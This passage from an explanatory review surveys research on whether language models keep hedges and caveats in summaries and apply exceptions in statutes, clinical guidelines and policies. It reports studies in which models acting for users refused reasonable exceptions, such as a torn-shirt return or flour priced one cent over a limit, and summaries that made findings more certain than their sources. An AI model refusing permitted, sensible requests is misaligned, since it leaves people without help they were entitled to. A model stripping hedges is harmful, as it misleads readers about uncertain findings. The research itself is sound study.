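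Both results could be right, because greedy decoding can preserve one kind of caveat and drop another. If a model has a 60% chance of copying the past tense from an abstract and a 40% chance of copying "may", greedy decoding will keep every past tense and drop every "may". That would improve the model's score on one study's measure and worsen it on the other's. Neither study measured these probabilities, so this explanation is a guess.

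Peters and Chin-Yee's evidence on temperature is also thinner than the rest of their study. Only 400 of their 4,900 summaries used a temperature of 0. None came from ChatGPT-4o or DeepSeek, because Peters and Chin-Yee used those models through chat websites that don't let users set the temperature. Given their standard error, the reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 50% to 88%.

Researchers could settle the question by running the same models on the same texts at several temperatures and scoring both scope and certainty. Until then, a low temperature is a reasonable way to get repeatable summaries, but there is little reason to expect it to preserve hedges. Du and colleagues used a temperature of 0 throughout, and their models still made about two in five terms definite.

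### What should count as an error

People don't agree well on how certain a sentence sounds. When 129 people compared pairs of texts for Belem and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5.4 mini's judgments had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The model is therefore at least as good a judge as one person, though that is a low standard given how much people disagree.

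Random errors by the judge weaken the totals more than the finding about direction. They inflate the totals because any perceived difference counts as distortion, but they should add about equally to both directions, which makes the tilt toward certainty look smaller than it is. In the news rewrites, the judge found more certainty in 39.7% of cases and less in 24.6%, a ratio of 1.6. If random errors had added 10 points to each figure, the true rates would be 29.7% and 14.6%, and the ratio would be 2.0.

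The size of the effect depends heavily on the threshold and the judge. When only clear differences are counted, the distortion rate in news rewrites falls to between 4% and 16%, although four of the five models still raise certainty more often than they lower it. With an older automatic measure, the rates for news rewrites were 29% to 42%. By that measure, Llama 3.3 mostly raised the certainty of X-ray sentences, but with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, it mostly lowered it.

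Peters and Chin-Yee's coders had an easier task, because tense and quantity words are easy to see. Their agreement with a third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But these features may not matter much. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that a broader statement can be a reasonable inference, and that abstracts in elite medical journals are an unusually strict standard. Authors draw wider conclusions in their own discussion sections, and readers may want a summary to draw some of those conclusions for them.

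Peters and Chin-Yee accept that many generalizations are justified and say they measured faithfulness to the source, not truth. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters adds that generalizing can seem harmless or even helpful until the reader notices that the meaning has changed. How much the meaning changes depends on the reader and the wording. The laypeople in *Generics in science communication* read generics broadly but responded less than psychologists to a change of tense. Using a generic in a summary for the public therefore does change the meaning, but counting every present-tense finding as an overgeneralization probably overstates the harm to lay readers.

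Every summary has to leave something out, so a missing detail is not automatically a fault. The study by Du and colleagues handles this best because it counts a hedge as lost only if the summary still mentions the diagnosis. With the plain prompt, the handoff summaries omitted 45 to 50% of the marked terms, and some of these omissions were no doubt sensible. Shortening "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" saves one word but misleads the doctor, whereas omitting the diagnosis only leaves the doctor with less information.

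Developers can easily miss this distinction when they check their own systems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions that developers used in production for an automatic judge of AI-written clinical notes. The instructions include a rule not to flag information that is in the conversation but missing from the note. By that rule, the judge should not flag a note that recommends tarvinol but leaves out the kidney exception.

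None of the three main studies counts exceptions. A summary that reads "Tarvinol probably lowered the risk of stroke in adults aged 40 to 75 with high blood pressure" keeps the past tense, the scope limit and the hedge, so it would pass all three tests even though it omits the exception for severe kidney disease.

### Larger and newer models

Most of the models in these studies were small or have since been replaced. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, but their newest models date from early 2025. Belem and colleagues repeated the news task with larger models from three companies. The lowering rates in the table are the total distortion minus the increases.

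| Model | Any change in certainty | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did clearly better than the small Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed the certainty of 74.8% of findings, but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4 nano. The direction of the changes also differed by company. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, so not every large model tends toward overconfidence.

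Larger models look better when they answer set questions about a paper. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted and appraised evidence from cancer research with no distortions in 75 answers, though with that sample size the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. They left out more than the smaller models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most. Models may keep more caveats when a question makes them look for them than when a request for a summary lets them decide what matters.

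Grawitch also ran Peters and Chin-Yee's three prompts on their own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The overgeneralizations didn't reliably appear, but he calls this result anecdotal, and one article is too few to establish a trend.

The most recent evidence comes from Liao and colleagues' study of defensive writing, which included GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When revising for peer review, GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and withdrew another 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and withdrew 0.4%. Asking GPT-6-astra for scientific accuracy without mentioning review had nearly as strong an effect. This request made claims narrower, whereas in 2025 asking for accuracy had made most models' summaries broader. Although the 2025 models were summarizing rather than revising, users can no longer assume that all errors will be in the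 same direction.

Smaller requests, such as polishing, seem to be safer. Even after three rounds of polishing their own output, GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had added almost no unsupported caveats. However, Liao and colleagues designed their main measure to detect added caveats, so a model that deleted "probably" from every sentence would have scored just as well.

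## Are exceptions applied when the rule is written out?

Missing an exception does more direct harm when a model decides a case than when it writes a summary, because somebody loses a benefit or gets the wrong drug, whereas a summary does harm only if somebody later relies on it. Statutes and clinical guidelines are good for testing whether models apply exceptions because they include explicit exceptions, often with counter-exceptions, and a tester can put the whole rule in the prompt.

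### One rule and four applicants

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on an invented statute about spacecraft crews, part of which has the form "A is required unless B, unless C". Crew members must show flight readiness, which means at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's license. Those aged 60 or older are exempt, but a counter-exception cancels this exemption for orbital missions.

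The table shows whether four applicants have to show flight readiness, first under the correct reading and then under three mistaken ones.

| Applicant | Correct reading | Orbital clause ignored | Both clauses ignored | Orbital clause read as a second exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, suborbital | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Aged 65, suborbital | no | no | yes | no |
| Aged 40, orbital | yes | yes | yes | no |
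| Aged 65, orbital | yes | no | yes | no |

Ignoring the counter-exception gives the right answer for three of the four applicants, and so does ignoring both clauses. In a real group of applicants the errors would be easier to miss, because few would be over 60. The grammar also allows the misreading in the last column, since a second "unless" could limit either the exemption or the requirement. A reader has to rule out that misreading by reasoning that a lawmaker would be unlikely to waive pilot training for the harder missions.

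The statute also exempts anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours, whatever their age or mission. An applicant therefore passes this part of the test if the following is true:

flight-ready OR (60 or older AND NOT orbital) OR at least 1,000 hours

A short program can evaluate this formula without error, so the hard part is getting from the prose to the formula.

### Which clause limits which

Chen, Li and colleagues tested that step directly in *From Statute to Control Flow* (KDD 2026). Their benchmark, NormBench, has 2,290 provisions: 1,524 from Chinese laws and local policies, 500 official English translations of Chinese provisions, and 266 from US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and company policies.

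The model has to turn each provision into a set of branches. Each branch contains a duty, permission or other legal effect and the conditions for it, and every part points to the exact words in the provision that support it. If an exception applies under condition T, the branch for the general rule must include "not T" and the branch for the exception must include T. The two branches can then never apply to the same case, and a checking program can detect an exception that has no place in the structure. The crew rule would have three branches:

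- **Under 60:** flight readiness required.
- **60 or older, not orbital:** flight readiness not required.
- **60 or older, orbital:** flight readiness required.

Chen and colleagues score how well a model links the clauses on a scale from 0 to 1. The score, called F1, combines the share of the model's links that are right (P) with the share of the correct links that it found (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

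If a model draws 10 links and 3 of them are among the 20 correct ones, precision (P) is 0.3, recall (R) is 0.15 and F1 is 0.2. The table shows this attachment score for provisions, or parts of provisions, by depth of exception.

| Model | No exception | One exception | Nested exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

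GPT-5.2's scores drop slightly when a rule has one exception and much more when that exception has its own exception. Chen and colleagues report that nesting still lowers scores when they compare texts of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. But scores are low even when there is no exception, so something besides exceptions also makes the task hard.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models often quote the right clause but attach it to the wrong clause. The source text supported about 79% of the passages GPT-5.2 quoted, while its overall attachment score was only 0.22. But part of this gap may come from the scoring. The benchmark identifies clauses by their exact words, so a link usually counts only if the model marks both of its clauses correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 0.42 for marking the right passages with the right labels. If we treat that score as the probability of marking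 one clause correctly, a model would mark both correctly about 0.42² = 18% of the time, even if it never confused which clause limits which.

The translated provisions are better evidence of confusion, because the Chinese and English versions of a law should produce the same structure. The average agreement between a model's two structures was 0.30 for GPT-5.2 and 0.38 for Claude Opus 4.5, again on a scale from 0 to 1, so each model often produced different structures for the same law. Some of the disagreement comes from the translations, which occasionally turn a clause that clearly limits an exception into what looks like a separate condition.

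People don't find the task easy either. Six legally trained annotators prepared the answer key, and on complex provisions two of them worked independently before comparing results. Their structures matched in 70.8% of cases at first and in 88.6% after discussion. They marked 8.6% of the material as ambiguous, mostly because it was unclear from the text which of two overlapping clauses should prevail.

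The annotators usually started from a draft by a language model. In a sample of 200 drafts, they accepted 40% without changing the structure, but only 25% of the drafts with nested exceptions. Models look better by this measure than by an attachment score of 0.07, perhaps because a person correcting a draft will accept any defensible structure, while the score is based on a match with one particular version. By both measures, nesting makes the task harder.

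Models specialized in law did much worse than general models. ChatLaw and LawGPT had attachment scores of 0.05 and LegalOne-8B had 0.03, while the general models scored 0.20 to 0.25. In texts that contained an exception, ChatLaw identified less than 1% of the clauses that trigger one, while GPT-5.2 identified 57%. Chen and colleagues suspect that legal training favored a lawyerly tone over precision. Size is another possible reason, since LegalOne has only 8 billion parameters and the general models are far larger. A fair test would compare each legal model with the general model it was built from.

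### From a map of the clauses to a decision

A model could draw a poor diagram of a statute and still decide cases correctly, so Chen and colleagues also tested models on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. They gave models the statute and the facts of a case, and in one condition they added a diagram of the clauses, made from the statute alone.

The diagram raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 37.8% to 42.0% but lowered that of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, from 45.7% to 41.1%. It made almost no difference to either model on a Chinese benchmark. The results are more informative when limited to cases where the statute has an exception, and then to those where the exception decides the outcome.

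| Model and cases | Statute only | With diagram |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, statute has an exception | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, exception decides the case | 25.7% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, statute has an exception | 48.4% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, exception decides the case | 42.2% | 38.0% |

Given only the statute, both models did worse on cases where the exception decided the outcome, as we would expect if they sometimes fell back on the general rule. The diagram helped DeepSeek mainly on these cases, but it hurt GPT-4o-mini on both kinds of case, and a wrong diagram could mislead any model. Another language model sorted the cases into these two kinds, so the line between them is uncertain.

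A translation into formal logic can also keep a rule's exceptions and lose the rule itself. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used models to translate an Australian telecommunications code into formal logic. They describe an incomplete translation that lists four situations in which a company may close a customer's complaint, such as when the customer agrees, but omits the general rule that the company must otherwise keep the complaint open. A program running on that translation would permit closing a complaint in those four situations but would not prohibit it in any other.

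### Errors that disappeared within weeks

Simpson and colleagues measured only the models' decisions. They wrote 225 cases under four sets of rules: two requirements for UK citizenship, the spacecraft statute, and an invented construction insurance policy modeled on clauses from the London market. Each model received the rules and a tidy list of facts, and had to decide whether the applicant or claim qualified.

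The leading models tested made no mistakes on the citizenship requirements, which offer several ways to qualify but no deep chains of exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right on the spacecraft statute and wrongly refused the applicant in the other seven. One was a 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 flight hours and no license, whom the exemption for experienced pilots should have covered. Another was a 60-year-old on an orbital mission who had 999 hours and a license. This applicant met the ordinary requirement and needed no exemption, so the exemptions that didn't apply may have caused the error.

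Simpson and colleagues then ran each of the seven missed cases ten more times, and the model got all 70 wrong. They calculate with 95% confidence that its chance of success on any one attempt was below 4.2%. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although they were repeats of only seven cases. Still, the errors were stable, so taking the majority answer from several attempts would not have fixed them.

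Most of these errors had gone by April. Claude Opus 4.6, tested under the same name and with the same prompt, got 67 of 68 right. GPT-5.4 had made no mistakes on the spacecraft statute and two on the insurance policy, but it made none on a longer version of the insurance test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct answers to 60 on the spacecraft statute.

Simpson and colleagues attribute these changes to unannounced updates by the developers, but errors in the study's testing software could also explain them. An earlier version of the study scored GPT-5.3 at 27% on a set of insurance cases because the software cut off some answers. The corrected score was 64%. The researchers also withdrew a result about GPT-5.4 that they could not reproduce. Whatever the cause, a hospital or immigration office that approved one of these models in March could not have relied on the March score in April.

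They also tried to correct Claude Opus 4.6's errors with a prompt that told it to evaluate each exemption separately and warned about chains of exceptions. Wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but wrong approvals rose from zero to 20, and the model's score fell to 44 of 68. It approved applicants with 499 flight hours, applicants with expired medical certificates, and older applicants on orbital missions. For the last group, it applied the age exemption but ignored its counter-exception. The same prompt caused only one error in GPT-5.4, so the side effect depends heavily on the model, and a better prompt might avoid it.

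These results come from people whose company, Aethis, develops a competing product, a rule engine that it is piloting in UK immigration work. A language model drafts the rules as code, and an ordinary program then applies the code to each case. The engine got all 225 cases right, but this was guaranteed because the answer key came from the same coded rules.

Nine LegalBench tasks are a fairer comparison because Aethis didn't write the answers. A language model extracted the facts and the engine applied the rule. Simpson and colleagues chose three of the tasks because they suited the engine, and had seen the test cases while tuning the rules. On these three, the engine got 96 of 99 cases right, compared with 88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 89 for GPT-5.4. On the other six, which were picked at random and were mostly simpler classification, the engine scored 94.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93.1%,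 a difference that could be due to chance. These results suggest that separate code helps with rules that have several interacting parts and adds little elsewhere.

In April, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder insurance cases. Claude Opus 4.7 got 18 right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19. GPT-5.4 got 19 at its default setting, where it answered without extended reasoning, and all 20 when set to reason first. All three models missed the same case, though GPT-5.4 missed it only at the default setting. Simpson and colleagues interpret this as a shared weakness in following the rule's structure. But the lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance specialist checked the answers, so the answer key could also be wrong on the case all three models missed.

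### Clinical guidelines

Doctors rarely have the facts in a list, so somebody first has to work out from the patient's record which exceptions apply, as with the 60-year-old man whose kidneys filter at a rate of 18.

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide the work similarly to Aethis. A language model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of facts, a program follows the guideline, and the model writes the treatment plan. Using small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they compared this system with several others in which the model applies the guideline itself.

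On a benchmark of 7,458 cases drawn from 440 guidelines, Qwen3 8B reached the right conclusion in 83.2% of cases by itself and 96.3% with the program. When several copies of the model discussed each case, accuracy fell to 77.2%, even though the discussion took about 20 model calls per case. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the program made almost no difference (69.7% against 68.8%).

Lu and colleagues also tested whether better prompts could replace the program. The model had to choose which of nine treatment situations applied to each lung cancer patient. Every method received the same facts about the patient, including the stage of the cancer. The table shows how often the choice matched the treating clinicians' plan exactly, and how often it matched at least the broad group.

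| Method | Exact situation | Broad group | Exact, metastatic cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of situations only | 38.3% | 54.4% | 4.9% |
| With the guideline's own entry rules | 59.5% | 75.2% | 49.1% |
| With rules and step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% | 52.1% |
| With rules, reasoning and nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% | 11.0% |
| Program | 79.9% | 94.2% | 86.8% |

Writing out the rules helped a lot, especially for patients whose cancer had spread. Step-by-step reasoning didn't improve the exact choice, but it raised agreement on the broad group to the program's level, a gain the study's title leaves out. Worked examples made the exact choice much worse. A few demonstrations evidently can't replace the thousands of worked scores from which a small model learned Staniek's exceptions.

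Even the program disagreed with the clinicians in one case in five. Some of these disagreements may be coding errors, and in others a clinician may have had good reason to depart from the guideline. The program also needs accurate facts. When Lu and colleagues ran it on a model's free-text description of the patient and a predicted cancer stage, its exact agreement fell from 67.0% to 24.7%.

More reasoning helped a larger model somewhat. In *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2 at its default and high reasoning settings on three sets of medical questions, and also gave it relevant guideline text.

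| Method | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning | 37.6 | 41.2 | 79.6 |
| High reasoning | 40.4 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Guideline text supplied | 45.7 | 69.9 | 90.5 |
| Guideline text with formal checks | 50.4 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

Supplying the guidelines helped more than extra reasoning on all three benchmarks. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the guideline text came from the benchmarks' own grading material. Fan and colleagues also based some corrections on failures on the same benchmarks they then reported, and they describe the results as fitted to these benchmarks.

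Their formal checks, unlike the legal tests, have to deal with records that don't mention the exception. The system marks each condition as supported, contradicted, both or unknown. An exclusion that the record supports blocks the guideline, but an unknown exclusion does not. A guideline recommending tarvinol would therefore still match a patient whose kidney function nobody had measured, although a good doctor would order the kidney test first. Blocking every guideline with an unknown exclusion would be worse, since no record covers everything.

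None of these clinical benchmarks separates exceptions from the rest of the guideline, so a model could gain several points by reasoning longer and still make the same mistakes with exceptions. An application test with matched patients would show whether that happens.

### Rules followed too rigidly

A model can also fail by refusing an exception that nobody wrote down but most people would make. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) describes a shirt company that accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition. A customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. Of the people surveyed, 72.7% would accept the return. The models nearly always refused, and OpenAI's o1 explained that the shirt didn't meet the policy.

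The study had ten such scenarios, each with six versions that differed in how far the case departed from the policy. It compared 303 people in the United States with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When a friend had asked for flour costing no more than $10 and the price was $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it. When a family earned one dollar too much for a welfare benefit, 79.1% approved the benefit. People were stricter about larger breaches. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it.

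The models mostly refused regardless of the size. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, and less often than Google's models, which were the most flexible, in 48. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step narrowed the average gap between its refusal rate and people's only slightly, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Asking models to follow an ethical theory also did little, because they used the theory to justify refusing. For example, when told to weigh consequences, GPT-4o argued that paying an extra cent might upset the friend.

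Part of the rigidity may come from the temperature, which DiSorbo and colleagues set to 0 for most of the models. At that setting, a model that leans only slightly toward refusing will refuse almost every time, while a group of people with the same leaning would give mixed answers. This can exaggerate the gap between models and people when people are divided. It can't explain the flour case, where nine in ten people chose the opposite of the model's most likely answer.

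The models also had to answer yes or no, whereas a sensible assistant might phone the friend, and a customer service agent might pass the torn shirt to a supervisor. The people's answers aren't always right either. An official who pays a benefit to a family above the legal limit may be breaking the law, and DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals might follow policies more closely than their participants did.

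Fine-tuning made the models more flexible. Training on 50 written explanations from people cut GPT-4o's average gap from 42.6 points to 15.9, while training on plain yes-or-no answers from all 303 people cut it only to 29.3. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no answers worked slightly better, cutting the gap from 37.4 to 16.2, compared with 21.9 for explanations. The models were also more flexible in scenarios they hadn't been trained on. DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether the models had simply learned to refuse less often, and concluded that they had not.

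The carryover would worry a hospital, because a model that learns to overlook one cent might also overlook a small breach of a drug's safety limit. The study didn't test rules that have to hold exactly. Simpson's exemption prompt shows how easily encouraging leniency can make a model too lenient.

### The letter and the spirit

People who accept the torn shirt are probably thinking about the policy's purpose. A shop wants to avoid taking back shirts that customers have worn or damaged, and this customer did neither. A model that could judge a rule by its purpose would be better able to recognize unwritten exceptions.

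*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested whether models apply exceptions when the rule is written out. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, and an unruly pet monkey does the reverse. People and models rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the visitor who brought the animal had broken the rule.

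Both wording and purpose affected the ratings of the 115 people and all four models in the first experiment. To rule out memorized answers, Nunes and colleagues wrote new scenarios after the models' training cutoffs. Unexpectedly, people gave the wording slightly less weight in the new scenarios, and so did every model. A later experiment tested four smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91 and never below 0.77, even when the researchers reworded the instructions or reversed the scale.

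Another experiment used the newest models in these studies of rules, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which judged the scenarios at low, medium and high reasoning effort. All of them took account of both the wording and the purpose of the rules, and for most of them the level of effort made no detectable difference. Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the wording as effort increased, with the effect of breaking the wording falling from 0.79 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra reasoning therefore did not make these models more literal, although extra time does have that effect on people.

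These models look far less rigid than those that refused to buy the flour. That may be because they are newer, but the tasks also differed. Nunes and colleagues told the models what each rule was for and asked whether somebody had broken it. DiSorbo and colleagues gave only the rule and asked the model to act on someone else's behalf. A model might judge that a guide dog doesn't really break a no-dogs rule, but still turn the dog away if the owner of the premises had put the model in charge of the door.

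Adding a purpose to the flour scenario would show how much of the difference comes from this. A model that follows the spirit of the rule should pay the extra cent if the friend set the limit to avoid being overcharged, but it should not buy the flour if the friend has exactly $10 left in a bank account that charges overdraft fees.
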